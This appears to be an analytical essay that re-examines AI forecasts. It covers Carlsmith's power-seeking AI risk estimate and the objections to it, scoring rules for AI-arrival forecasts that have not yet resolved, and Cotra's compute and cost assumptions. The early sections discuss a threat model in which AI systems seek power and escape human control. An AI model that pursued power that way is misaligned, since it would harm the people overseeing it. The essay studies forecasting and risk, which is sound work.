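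The second row raises Carlsmith's probability that the systems will arrive by ten points, the same amount that Cotra's 2022 update added to her probability for 2050. This adds less than one point to his risk estimate. Even certainty that the systems will arrive adds less than three points. Certainty about both arrival and incentives leaves the product just under 10 percent, though the point or two that Carlsmith allowed for catastrophes outside his premises would bring the total above 10 percent. The last row reaches the same level with much smaller increases, of five to ten points in each of five premises.

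Earlier AI can't plausibly explain the revision unless it also changes the probabilities of the last four premises, which it may. When Carlsmith defended his estimate of 40 percent for the third premise, he said that 50 years was a long time to make progress on controlling what AI systems aim at. If the systems arrive in 2035, researchers will have had 14 of those years.

The speed of progress also affects the estimate, and a forecaster who expects AI to automate AI research will usually expect advanced AI to arrive sooner and progress to be faster. Carlsmith wrote that people might contain a series of worsening failures if each one led to recalls, laws or international agreements, and that nuclear accidents had helped to reduce the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States. If AI research is increasingly automated, there is less time for such responses between one generation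 of systems and the next. A lead of a few months would also give a developer a larger advantage in capability over everyone else. These effects would raise the probabilities of the fourth and fifth premises.

If AI systems arrive earlier, the estimate also rises because it counts only catastrophes that happen by 2070. Systems that arrive in 2065 have five years to cause one, while systems that arrive in 2035 have 35. Carlsmith noted that a later deadline would have raised his numbers, and earlier arrival lengthens the same period.

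Shorter timelines might also lower the estimate by making the third premise less likely. Carlsmith observed that timelines affect how much researchers can learn about dangerous systems from today's. The sooner dangerous systems arrive, the more they will probably resemble systems that researchers can already study.

If the first effects outweigh the opposing ones, and earlier AI raises the probability of the first premise to 85 percent and of the third and fifth to 50 percent each, the product is 10.5 percent. A change in timelines could therefore have produced the whole revision, but mostly through the premises about safety and control. Carlsmith's 2023 explanation also concerns those later premises, since it assumes that the systems exist.

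### The multiple stage objection

Yudkowsky thinks the original estimate was low because of how Carlsmith calculated it. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, he called the report "a blatant Multiple Stage Fallacy". The fallacy is to divide a claim into many steps, give each a probability that sounds reasonable, and multiply them to get a small number.

Carlsmith had discussed the problem in 2021, citing Yudkowsky, and described three ways it could arise. People may fail to imagine properly that the earlier premises have come true. They may hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so each extra premise lowers the estimate. And the conclusion may be true even if one of the premises is false.

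A made-up example shows how much the first of these can matter. Suppose humanity is equally likely to turn out careless or careful with AI, and catastrophe takes three bad steps. Each step has a 70 percent chance if people are careless and a 10 percent chance if they are careful. Averaged over the two cases, each step has a 40 percent chance, and multiplying the three gives 6.4 percent. The correct answer is the average of 0.7³ and 0.1³, or about 17 percent, because once the first bad step has happened, people are probably careless. The second step then has a 62.5 percent chance, and if it happens too, the third has a chance of almost 69 percent.

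Carlsmith did try to estimate each premise's probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true. He wrote that assuming the second and third premises raised his probability for the fourth a lot, and he put it at 65 percent. To check whether using many premises had biased his estimate downward, he rewrote the argument with three premises, which he gave 65, 35 and 20 percent. Their product is 4.6 percent, slightly below his original estimate of about 5 percent, whereas reducing such a bias should have raised the estimate. He also reversed the wording, asking how likely things were to go well at each stage, and again reached about 95 percent for avoiding catastrophe. But he conceded that these tests were weak, because he had already grown used to his original six probabilities.

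He agreed that the third problem was real and made his estimate a lower bound. For instance, someone might deploy a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of curiosity without any strong incentive. In the forum discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he said he didn't think such cases made up more than perhaps half of the risk. If they made up half, the total would be about 10 percent, instead of the 6 or 7 percent he had reached by adding a percentage point or two.

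Others in that discussion argued about the method in general. One doubted that a six-step argument with a probability for each step had ever produced much insight, and contrasted it with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's habit of examining a single argument from every side. Carlsmith replied that Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* also makes a many-step argument, but without probabilities. Another commenter said that good forecasters often break questions down, though seldom into as many as six parts, because people tend to overestimate how easily one alarming event leads to the next. This commenter also warned of the opposite mistake, in which someone lists several routes to a disaster, finds none of them too improbable, and concludes that the disaster must be likely.

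In a further reply, a commenter argued that multiplying probabilities goes most wrong when the steps share a cause, such as people working hard and competently towards a goal. The forecaster should then estimate the strength of that cause directly. The commenter thought this applied to some arguments about AI but still regarded the case for catastrophe as "a brittle and conjunctive thing". It requires that people can build the system, that they choose to, and that the system turns against them even though they had every reason to prevent it.

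Carlsmith expected that most people who rejected his answer would also reject his probabilities. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published comments disagreeing with the report. The Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, listed three disagreements about substance, the first being his much shorter timelines, and one about method.

Carlsmith's 2023 explanation partly supports the critics' complaint about his 5 percent estimate. The first fault on his own list was the difficulty of imagining that earlier premises had come true, and he later found that he had not properly imagined a world in which the first premise was true. His explanation doesn't show that every six-step argument has the same flaw.

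### How confident to be in safety

The commenter who objected most strongly to the implied 95 percent confidence, whom Carlsmith addressed as Rob, asked what would have changed Carlsmith's mind, and what a world heading for catastrophe would look like if the world of 2021 could not move him above about 6 percent. Carlsmith answered that he would go higher if his specific reasons for doubt fell away. He would also be moved by a body of experts as large and well established as climate scientists, with models as good as theirs, or by successful predictions of similar catastrophes decades ahead. But he resisted the demand that his method detect the danger in every world where it is real. He said that if someone has been wrong in 99 of his last 100 predictions, you should doubt the next one, even if it turns out to be right.

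One reader responded to Rob's question by listing signs of a world in which such fears would be more plausible. People there would more single-mindedly pursue things that are useful for almost any purpose, such as money and a longer life. They would do much more research on ageing and would rarely take holidays except to recover before earning more. The reader linked this to whether AI systems will want to take over the world. People would also handle danger worse. They would be far worse at coordinating, aeroplanes would crash much more often, and a nuclear war would have followed the Second World War. The economy would strongly favour general ability over specialisation, which the reader connected with how general AI systems will be.

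Rob's own estimate shows that little of the dispute was about dates. He considered AI that could match the best human thinkers in two unrelated sciences, and put the chance of catastrophe above 95 percent if the first such systems were as hard to understand as GPT-3 and nothing else had already overturned the world order. Carlsmith's 2021 numbers implied about 8 percent once his own, somewhat different, systems became possible, and agreeing on timelines would not have closed that gap.

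Rob also suspected that some people privately put the risk at 25 or 70 percent but looked for reasons to publish a figure between 1 and 10 percent, because a higher one would make them look like cranks. He said he didn't know whether this applied to Carlsmith. Others replied that most people who work on AI safety chose the field because they were already worried, so their higher estimates need some discounting too. Both biases are plausible, but we can't work out the right estimate from them.

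Some people see no reason to go above the revised figure. A commenter in Yudkowsky's thread, who had some knowledge of Open Philanthropy's thinking around 2020, would have said that it put the chance of ruin at roughly 10 percent. In December 2025 the commenter thought this estimate still seemed fine, because so little empirical evidence on the question had come in. If the commenter is right about what Open Philanthropy believed, Carlsmith's revision brought him close to his colleagues' existing view.

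In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad questions an earlier step in the argument, the claim that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek power because power helps with almost any goal. He argues that the case for catastrophe needs a strong version of this claim and that none of the leading defences establishes one. If he is right, the third and fourth premises lose much of their support. But his objection is to the arguments people have offered, so the behaviour of actual AI systems could still support the strong version.

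## Scoring a forecast that has not yet come due

Yudkowsky and others treat Cotra's 2050 median as a failed prediction, although 2050 is 24 years away and transformative AI has not arrived. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an imagined dialogue Yudkowsky wrote in December 2021 to criticise Cotra's method, opens with a forecast that is easier to score. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec projected that strong AI would arrive around 2010, and a few years after 2010 he was clearly wrong. Cotra spread her probability over most of a century, so arrival in 2035 or 2075 would not refute her. A grader can say only whether she gave the actual arrival date more or less probability than someone else did.

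Statisticians usually make that kind of comparison over many events. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) describes scoring two forecasters on every case, such as each day's weather, and preferring the one with the better average. Transformative AI arrives only once, so luck doesn't average out.

The event also hasn't happened yet. Yanagisawa (2023), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis*, calls such data right-censored, meaning we know only that the event had not happened up to a certain time. Medical researchers have the same problem when a study ends before some patients have fallen ill.

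### Two scoring rules

A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an outcome into a penalty. The rule is proper if forecasters minimize their expected penalty by stating the probability they believe. Suppose someone thinks an event has a 30 percent chance, and the penalty is the gap between the stated probability p and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The expected penalty is 0.3 + 0.4p, so the forecaster does best by claiming the event is impossible. The Brier score, which squares the gap, is proper, and in this example its expected penalty is lowest at exactly 30 percent.

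For a forecast of a date, the simplest proper rule is the logarithmic score:

log penalty = −ln f(t)

Here t is the date of the event and f(t) is the probability density the forecaster gave that date, in practice the probability for that year. A forecaster who gave the right year 2 percent gets a penalty of 3.9, and one who gave it 8 percent gets 2.5. The difference between two forecasters' penalties is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule, so it measures how far the outcome should shift our trust from one to the other.

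The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) uses the whole distribution:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{t ≤ x})² dx

F(x) is the forecast probability that the event has happened by date x. The other term is 0 before the event and 1 from then on. The rule squares the difference between them at each date and adds up the squares. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that this amounts to adding up the Brier scores for every possible deadline. The result is in years, and if a forecaster names a single date with certainty, it equals the number of years by which that date is wrong.

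The log score requires a probability for the year in question, and forecasters rarely publish one for every year. Cotra's personal view in 2020 was 15 percent by 2036 and 50 percent by 2050. Spreading the difference evenly gives 2.5 percentage points a year, but other ways of filling the gap are just as consistent with what she wrote. The CRPS requires the whole curve and, as *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts with scoringRules* (2017) notes, works only for forecasts with a finite average date. Cotra's forecast doesn't have one. Her report gave almost 80 percent by 2100, according to *Biological Anchors*, and put no dates on the rest, so the squared gap between forecast and outcome never shrinks to zero and the penalty grows without limit. A grader can avoid this by stopping the sum at 2100, but the score then can't distinguish a forecast of 2101 from a forecast of never.

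### What non-arrival is worth

Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, adapt both rules to events that haven't happened. They limit the forecast in the same way that time has limited the observation, by merging all dates after the grading date c into one outcome, "not yet", and scoring that. While nothing has happened, the penalties are:

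log penalty so far = −ln(1 − F(c))

CRPS so far = ∫ F(x)² dx, from the start of the forecast to c

Both depend only on the probability the forecaster gave to dates up to c. Two people who agree about the years to 2026 have the same score today, even if one has a median of 2035 and the other of 2090. Anyone who said that transformative AI would never come has the best possible score so far. Jonkers and colleagues give the example of a medical study that follows patients for two years, where any claim about the five-year risk is an extrapolation. For the same reason, no scoring rule can yet grade Cotra's median.

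As an illustration, an invented rival forecast gives transformative AI a 30 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2026, adds 8 points a year through 2031, and spreads the last 30 points evenly over the following 30 years. Cotra's 2020 model gave about 5 percent by 2028, so it gave at most that by the end of 2026. Using 5 percent, her forecast gave non-arrival by then a probability of 0.95, against the rival's 0.70, a ratio of 1.36. Someone who started out giving the two forecasts equal weight should now give hers 58 percent and the rival's 42 percent. A forecast that gave no chance of arrival by then would have done only slightly better against the rival, with a ratio of 1.43.

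The table adds three possible arrival dates. The CRPS calculation joins the published points of Cotra's forecast with straight lines and stops at 2100. Lower scores are better.

| Outcome | Log penalty, Cotra | Log penalty, rival | CRPS, Cotra | CRPS, rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing by the end of 2026 | 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.005 years | 0.18 years |
| Arrival in mid-2030 | 4.3 | 2.5 | 18 years | 2 years |
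| Arrival in mid-2038 | 3.7 | 4.6 | 12 years | 5 years |
| Arrival in mid-2045 | 3.7 | 4.6 | 9.0 years | 9.6 years |

After six years, Cotra's model has a small lead, but it would lose that lead if transformative AI arrived in 2030. Its probability rises from about 5 percent by 2028 to 9 percent by 2031, which puts about 1.3 percent on the year 2030. The rival puts 8 percent on that year, so it would then lead by a factor of six, even counting the penalty for its high probabilities in the years when nothing happened.

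For arrival in 2038, the two rules favor different forecasts. The log score depends only on the probability assigned to the year of arrival, and Cotra gave that year more. The CRPS also gives credit for near misses, and the rival had put most of its probability just a few years too early. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) warns that proper rules can rank forecasts differently when none of them is perfect.

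The formulas for grading early also assume that the date of grading is unrelated to the date of the event. This holds if the grader fixes a date in advance, such as the end of 2026, but may not if someone writes a retrospective because AI suddenly seems close.

### Three ways to grade early

The fact that an event hasn't happened yet is weak evidence about a forecast of it, so anyone who wants to judge the forecast before then needs other evidence. One option is to check the quantities that went into the forecast, such as spending on training, the price of computation and the rate of algorithmic progress. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* takes this approach, which has the advantage of using measurements that are available every year.

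Nobody has trained a transformative model, so the computation it requires, the most uncertain part of Cotra's calculation, hasn't been measured. Mistakes can also cancel. In the toy version of her model with round numbers, available computation reaches the requirement in 2051. The date stays the same if the true requirement is a thousand times higher and one of the three trends grows a hundredfold per decade instead of tenfold. A forecaster could therefore get the date right despite being wrong about two quantities. An error in the requirement alone could also put the forecast decades off, even if every measurable input was correct.

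Proper scoring rules are also of little use for these inputs. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, complained that Cotra had entered core variables, such as the halving time of computing prices, as single fixed values. A grader can measure how far a fixed value missed, but not how likely Cotra thought a miss of that size was.

Another option is to ask how much probability the forecast gave to what has happened so far. In his retrospective, Alexander argues that AI systems can already do most tasks that take people a few seconds, and many that take hours, without having transformed anything, so the anchor with a horizon of seconds must be wrong. Cotra gave her short-horizon anchor 20 percent, so on this reading the other 80 percent of her probability has not been ruled out. But the argument relies on METR's measurements of how long a task a model can complete. Cotra's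 horizons describe how long it takes to get feedback in training, and a model that gets feedback every few seconds might still complete tasks that take people hours. The verdict can therefore depend on which observation the grader matches to which part of the forecast.

The probability that a forecast gave to what happened also depends on how much detail the grader includes. If a forecaster gave even odds to each of three independent developments and all three happened, the forecast gave the combination only 12.5 percent. Adding more details can make this probability arbitrarily small, so it is informative only when compared with the probability another forecaster gave to the same outcome. Few people in 2020 had published a distribution detailed enough for that comparison.

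The remaining option is to compare the old forecast with what forecasters believe now. Alexander also does this. He writes that a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible, because current opinion ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s. He adds that Cotra's model gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as today's median. He may be right, but today's median is also a guess about an event that hasn't happened.

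This method is flawed because graders who fill in the unknown arrival date with their own forecast will tend to favor the old forecast that agrees with them most closely. Under a proper rule, forecasters expect the lowest penalty for the distribution that matches their own beliefs. For example, Cotra in 2020 gave a 15 percent chance that transformative AI would arrive by the end of 2036, and the invented rival gives 75 percent. On the log score, a grader expects the rival to win if their own probability is above 43 percent, and Cotra to win if it is below. Karnofsky, who is now above 50 percent, would pick the rival, while Cotra in 2022, at 35 percent, would have picked her own old forecast.

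Jonkers and colleagues tested a related shortcut on simulated data, where they knew the true distribution. Some existing scores need an estimate of what will happen after the observations stop, and the shortcut is to take that estimate from the forecast being graded. In one setup, several scores computed this way ranked the true distribution last of five. The same scores ranked it first when the estimate came from the true distribution, but nobody grading AI forecasts knows the true distribution.

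### Changing the target

All of these methods assume that the forecasts are of the same event. Cotra forecasts AI that speeds up world economic growth tenfold, to 20–30 percent a year, but *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* calls her forecast an AGI timeline. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can, and it could exist for years before growth reached 20 percent. Other forecasters now give dates for an automated coder, meaning AI that can take over the programming at an AI company. This would probably come even earlier than AGI.

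Suppose automated coders arrive in 2029, AI that can do any remote job arrives in 2035, and tenfold growth arrives in 2046. Cotra's 2050 median would then be 21, 15 or 4 years late, depending on the milestone. A rival median of 2030 would be one year late for the first milestone, five years early for the second and 16 years early for the third. Replacing transformative AI with an easier milestone therefore makes a late forecast look worse and an early one look better.

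A commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* objected to the criticism of Cotra for this reason. They quoted her definition, said that a median of about 2050 was still reasonable for that event, and gave their own median as around 2045. This is a minority view among people discussing her report, but nothing in the world economy so far contradicts it.

Some ambiguity remains even under the original definition, which depends on how fast the economy would grow if people used the software everywhere it was profitable. If regulation or slow adoption kept actual growth at 3 percent, graders could disagree about whether transformative AI had arrived, and they need an arrival date to score the forecast.

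### The 2037 crossover

Another commenter in the thread argued that Cotra's dates might not have held up worse than Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky had never published a forecast, so the commenter inferred one from two of his statements. In 2017 Yudkowsky made a half-serious bet at even odds with the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would kill everyone by January 1, 2030. In December 2022 he wrote on Twitter that parents conceiving that day "may have a fair chance" of seeing their child reach kindergarten, which the commenter placed in September 2028. The commenter therefore took 2028 to 2030 as Yudkowsky's median.

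To compare Cotra's and Yudkowsky's forecasts on the same target, the commenter chose a new one, AI that could kill everyone and then run the economy on its own without major disruptions. The commenter guessed that Cotra's median for this would have been about 2056. Yudkowsky did better if such AI comes before 2037, and Cotra did if it comes later. The commenter gave it a 55 percent chance of coming by 2037 and so considered Yudkowsky "mildly ahead".

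The commenter didn't say which scoring rule gives 2037. With only medians available, the obvious rule is to favor the forecast whose median is closer to the actual date, which puts the crossover halfway between the two medians. That rule is proper for medians. A grader could also compare ratios of waiting time, so that for a forecast made in 2020, a wait twice as long as predicted counts as the same size of error as a wait half as long.

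| Yudkowsky's median | Cotra's median | Crossover by distance in years | Crossover by ratio of waiting time from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 2050 | 2039 | 2035 |
| 2030 | 2050 | 2040 | 2037 |
| 2028 | 2056 | 2042 | 2037 |
| 2030 | 2056 | 2043 | 2039 |

Measuring error in years never puts the crossover at 2037. With the commenter's 2056, only the ratio rule does, and only if Yudkowsky's median is 2028. The ratio rule is defensible, since being five years out matters more for a forecast of 2030 than for one of 2080. But its result depends on the starting year, and Yudkowsky made the two remarks in 2017 and 2022. If the crossover is 2042 or 2043, the commenter's beliefs make Yudkowsky even more likely to come out ahead, because the chance of arrival by then must be at least 55 percent and is presumably higher.

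Comparing medians also ignores how confident each forecaster was. Rules that score the whole distribution would account for this, but Yudkowsky never gave a distribution, and the result depends heavily on the one a grader invents for him. With the illustrative rival from the earlier table, whose median is 2029, the log score favours Cotra for arrivals from 2032 onwards, and the CRPS only from late 2044. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* explains that the log score favours the same forecaster whether a grader measures time in years or in ratios, while other proper rules may not. So 2037 is a reasonable guess at the crossover, but it could easily be five years earlier or later.

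Yudkowsky rejected the comparison, replying that one can "do better by saying “I don’t know”" than by saying a lot of wrong things. By his account, he had told Cotra that neither of them knew, that her premises were clearly false, and that if she insisted on knowing which way she was wrong, her timelines were too long. Later in the thread he said he had been telling people for years to stop trading dates as if they were astrological signs.

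The commenter wasn't persuaded. Yudkowsky had pushed back hard against 2050 and, as far as the commenter knew, only once against very early dates. He also kept calling people who had believed in 2050 fools. The commenter thought this would be unfair if AGI came after 2037, and inferred that Yudkowsky must be confident it would come sooner. The argument has some merit, since Yudkowsky himself conceded in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that his behaviour seemed to reveal a median well before 2050. But the bet and the remark about kindergarten are weak evidence for a median of 2028, because both were partly jokes and both were about everyone dying, which requires more than AI that is able to kill everyone.

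If we take Yudkowsky at his word and score only the direction of his disagreement with Cotra, he can't gain much. Saying that her dates are too late means giving transformative AI more than a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2050, where she gave exactly 50. If it does arrive by then, a forecaster who said 60 percent beats her by a factor of 1.2, and one who was certain beats her by only a factor of two.

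Whether "I don't know" scores better than a wrong model depends on how a grader converts it into probabilities. Spreading the probability evenly over the hundred years from 2021 would have given 2030 a 1 percent chance, slightly less than Cotra's model did. Spreading it over 40 years would have given 2030 a 2.5 percent chance, nearly twice what her model gave.

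## Forecast and actual training compute and cost

Cotra's 2020 assumptions imply that the largest training run of 2025 would use about 4e26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known runs of that year, for xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, used about 4.6e26 and 5e26. When Cotra did most of her work, the largest run on record was AlphaStar's, at 1.3e23 FLOP. She therefore predicted a roughly three-thousandfold increase and came within about 20 percent of the estimate for Grok 4. But she seems to have been wrong, in opposite directions, about the cost of the run and the amount of computation a dollar buys.

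### What Cotra assumed

Cotra based her 2020 figure of 1e17 FLOP per dollar on the rental price of the V100, an Nvidia chip that cost about $1 an hour. A V100 can perform at most about 1.25e14 FLOP per second. Chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so she assumed they would reach a third of their maximum speed. An hour's rent then buys:

1.25e14 × 1/3 × 3,600 ≈ 1.5e17 FLOP

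Cotra expected FLOP per dollar to double every 2.5 years. Progress had been slower than that between 2008 and 2018 but faster in the preceding decades. She also expected chips designed for deep learning to bring a one-time gain of about sixfold within five to ten years. Moving data accounted for 70 to 80 percent of a chip's cost, and keeping memory closer to the arithmetic units could cut the total cost by a factor of three. Using less precise numbers, with 8 bits instead of 16, could halve the remaining cost.

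Cotra had little confidence in these estimates. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, quotes her as calling them "the most likely to be knowably mistaken" of all the numbers in the report. Cotra had not interviewed hardware experts or read the semiconductor industry's own forecasts.

Spending had to grow much faster than FLOP per dollar. At Cotra's price, AlphaStar's training run cost a little over $1 million, and she guessed that companies had already trained unreleased models for $2 million to $8 million. She thought it quite likely that someone would complete a $20 million run by the end of 2020 and an $80 million run by the end of 2021. For 2025 she assumed $1 billion, which meant doubling AlphaStar's cost about every six months. The forecast for that year is then:

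1e17 × 2^(5/2.5) FLOP per dollar × $1 billion = 4e26 FLOP

Cotra expected spending to grow more slowly after 2025. She worked backwards from what a company could afford in 2040. Microsoft and Alphabet each had more than $100 billion in cash, and the market value of large technology companies was about ten times their cash. She thought such a company might borrow 10 to 50 percent of its market value to train a transformative model, and so could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on the project. She expected the whole project, including salaries, data and smaller experiments, to cost 2 to 10 times as much as the final training run, which left about $100 billion for the run itself.

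Spending has to double about every two years to grow from $1 billion in 2025 to $100 billion in 2040. Cotra also capped spending at 1 percent of the largest national economy's GDP, based on US spending on the Manhattan and Apollo projects. Once spending reached the cap, it would grow with that economy, at about 3 percent a year.

### Estimating an undisclosed training run

AI companies rarely publish how much computation they use, so Epoch AI usually has to estimate it. When a developer discloses the size of the model and the amount of training data, the calculation is simple:

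training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token, two to process the token and four to adjust the model. For example, Meta disclosed that it trained Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8e25 FLOP.

When those numbers are secret, researchers can estimate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, their maximum speed, the share of that speed they achieve, and the length of the run. For example, 100,000 chips with a maximum speed of 1e15 FLOP per second each, running for 90 days at 40 percent of that speed, would use 3.1e26 FLOP. If the run actually lasted 120 days at 50 percent, the total would be 5.2e26 FLOP, and if it lasted 60 days at 30 percent, it would be 1.6e26 FLOP.

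Outsiders often know roughly how many chips a company has but must guess how long and how efficiently it used them, so their estimates of training compute can easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. If they don't know the number of chips either, they may have to work from the price customers pay for the model or from its performance compared with other models, which is even less reliable.

Epoch AI's figures are therefore too uncertain to show whether 4e26 or 5e26 is the better forecast for 2025, but they are precise enough to count against a forecast ten times as high. Cotra's forecast also included models that companies train but don't release, so it was too low if a company secretly completed a much larger run in 2025.

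### The cost of one run

Cotra's $1 billion was the cost of computation for a single final training run. A company's total compute budget is much larger because it also covers experiments, failed runs and serving finished models to customers. Its investment in data centres can be larger still, because the equipment lasts for years. For example, a company that builds a $5 billion data centre with a four-year life, and uses all of it for three months to train one model, has spent about $310 million of that investment on the run.

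Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $400 million on training GPT-4.5, which it released in February 2025. By that estimate, Cotra's forecast for the cost of a training run was 2.5 times too high. The forecast looks seven times too low if it is compared with OpenAI's total compute costs in 2024, which were about $7 billion. The GPT-4.5 run was equivalent to less than 6 percent of that total.

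In his retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander credits Cotra and Davidson with more or less predicting the data-centre boom of the past few years. The boom fits Cotra's expectation that companies would pay far more for computation, but it doesn't confirm her $1 billion figure, because companies also build data centres to serve customers.

Cotra's figures for earlier years also look high. The usual estimate for GPT-3 in 2020 is $4.6 million, while her figure for that year was $20 million. An early Epoch AI estimate puts GPT-4 at $50 million in 2022, while her figure was $80 million by the end of 2021. Hadshar's follow-up post, *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?*, points out that both of her figures could still be right if unreleased models cost 2 to 8 times as much as public ones, as Cotra believed. That difference is hard to check, and the same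 explanation could be used to defend any forecast that turned out too high.

In 2022 Cotra wrote that a downturn in technology shares had made a billion-dollar run by 2025 seem a little less likely. Her conservative forecast had been $300 million, which is closer than $1 billion to the estimate for GPT-4.5. In 2023 Hadshar chose $650 million, the midpoint between Cotra's two figures, and called the choice somewhat arbitrary.

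Still, $1 billion was a reasonable forecast for 2025. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* reports that the cost of final training runs grew by 0.49 orders of magnitude (about 3.1 times) a year between 2009 and 2022. Starting from GPT-3's $4.6 million in mid-2020, that trend reaches about $920 million by early 2025. Costs actually grew about 2.6 times a year, to $400 million for GPT-4.5, so Cotra's forecast was too high mainly because cost growth slowed.

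### What a dollar buys

Cotra's original estimate of the price of computation was too high. GPT-4 took roughly 3e25 FLOP to train, so at a cost of $50 million, OpenAI got about 6e17 FLOP per dollar in 2022. Cotra's assumptions give 1.7e17 for that year, less than a third as much. The comparison for 2025 is rougher because the largest computation estimate is for Grok 4, while the cost estimate is for GPT-4.5. If Grok 4 cost about the same as GPT-4.5, xAI got about 1.25e18 FLOP per dollar. Cotra's figure was 4e17, about a third as much.

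Her error looks larger if we measure it by the purchase price of chips. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* cites an Epoch AI estimate of 4.2e18 FLOP per dollar for the best chip available in 2023. Extending that estimate along Epoch AI's trend for leading chips gives about 6e18 for 2025, fifteen times Cotra's figure. But a training run gets much less per dollar, because the chips don't work at full speed and the company also pays for networking, electricity and buildings. Cotra needed to know how much computation a training budget would buy, so the estimates from actual runs are the better test.

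Her assumption that FLOP per dollar would double every 2.5 years has held up well. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* finds that, from 2006 to 2021, performance per dollar doubled every 2.07 years for GPUs typically used in machine-learning research and every 2.95 years for the top GPUs at any given time. Her figure is almost exactly midway between the two. The figures for GPT-4 and Grok 4 imply a doubling time of a little under three years, though two uncertain estimates are weak evidence about a trend.

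### The tenfold correction

In her 2022 update Cotra gave three reasons why 1e17 FLOP per dollar had been too low for 2020.

- The V100 dated from 2018, and its successor, the A100, did two to three times as much per dollar. Nvidia released the A100 in 2020.
- Large AI companies paid a half to a third of the rental price she had used.
- Developers had learned to run chips at about half their maximum speed instead of a third.

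She multiplied the middle values of the ranges to get a correction of 2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5, or about 9.4. This raised the 2020 figure to 9.4e17 FLOP per dollar. She kept the same doubling time, so the 2025 figure rose from 4e17 to 3.8e18.

The table compares the resulting forecasts for 2025 with the estimate for Grok 4. The last row again assumes that Grok 4 cost as much as GPT-4.5.

| Version | FLOP per dollar | Cost of largest run | Computation | Ratio to Grok 4 |
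|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's 2020 report | 4e17 | $1 billion | 4e26 | 0.8 |
| Corrected price | 3.8e18 | $1 billion | 3.8e27 | 7.6 |
| Corrected price with her conservative cost | 3.8e18 | $300 million | 1.1e27 | 2.3 |
| Estimates for actual runs | 1.25e18 | $400 million | 5e26 | 1 |

The correction therefore makes the 2025 compute forecast much worse, unless it comes with a large cut in forecast spending. The original forecast set the price of compute about three times too high and spending 2.5 times too high, and these errors roughly offset each other. The corrected forecast overestimates both spending and the amount of compute each dollar buys, so the errors multiply.

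Cotra was right that her original 2020 estimate of FLOP per dollar was too low, but she probably overcorrected. Her new estimate is about three times too high for 2025, so it misses by as much as the old one did. It is also 2.7 times too high for GPT-4 in 2022. Raising the 2020 estimate by a factor of about three would have fitted both years well. The correction was uncertain because it multiplies three rough factors. The low ends of her ranges give a correction of 6 and the high ends give 13.5.

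This verdict could change if the estimate of GPT-4's cost is wrong. If OpenAI paid $20 million instead of $50 million, it got 1.5e18 FLOP per dollar, close to Cotra's corrected figure of 1.6e18 for 2022. The corrected forecast of computation for 2025 would still be too high, because that comparison doesn't depend on estimates of what OpenAI or xAI paid.

### Training length

Cotra's cost calculation already includes the length of training runs, although Alexander writes that she and Davidson ignored it. She used the cost of computation for one run, at a price based on hourly rent, so a run that lasts twice as long costs twice as much. Length would matter separately if spending meant the price of the chips and data centres, because a company that trains for six months gets twice as much computation from the same equipment as one that trains for three.

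Because Cotra's formula didn't include training length as a separate variable, it had no limit on how long training could take. In principle, a company could reach 1e30 FLOP by running 100,000 chips like those in the example above for about 800 years. Cotra did notice the problem in one case, writing in a footnote that a model with a long effective horizon would probably have to perform thousands of forward passes (single runs of an input through the network) per second during training, or training would take too long.

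### Growth after 2025

Alexander's retrospective reproduces John Crox's 2025 comparison of the forecast growth rates with Epoch AI's measurements. In that comparison, Epoch AI's growth rate for physical computation is 3.6 times a year. The table below compares this with the rates derived from Cotra's report and includes Epoch AI's separate figures for cost and FLOP per dollar. Each number is a yearly multiple, so 1.4 means growth of 40 percent a year.

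| Quantity | Cotra, 2020 to 2025 | Cotra, after 2025 | Epoch AI's measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest run | 4 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| FLOP per dollar | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.35 to 1.6 |
| Physical computation | 5.3 | 1.9 | 3.6 |

Epoch AI has also published a higher growth rate for physical computation, 4.6 times a year. Multiplying the growth in cost (2.6 times a year) by the low estimate for growth in FLOP per dollar (1.35 times a year) gives only about 3.5 times a year. Part of the gap may come from measuring the quantities over different periods.

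Alexander says Cotra was pretty close on both spending and FLOP per dollar. She was close on the growth in FLOP per dollar, but her forecast growth rate for spending was too high before 2025 and is well below the measured trend after 2025. Alexander also says Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute, which includes better algorithms, to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year. Cotra's own rates for the years after 2025 give a factor of only about 2.4, even with the 30 percent a year that he attributes to algorithms.

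Her forecast was accurate for 2025, but it will soon be far too low if training compute keeps growing at the measured rate. Her original assumptions imply that a training run in 2030 would cost about $5.7 billion and use 9e27 FLOP. If compute grows 3.6 times a year from Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP, a run in 2030 would use 3e29 FLOP, more than 30 times as much. Even with her corrected price, the forecast would be less than a third of 3e29 FLOP.
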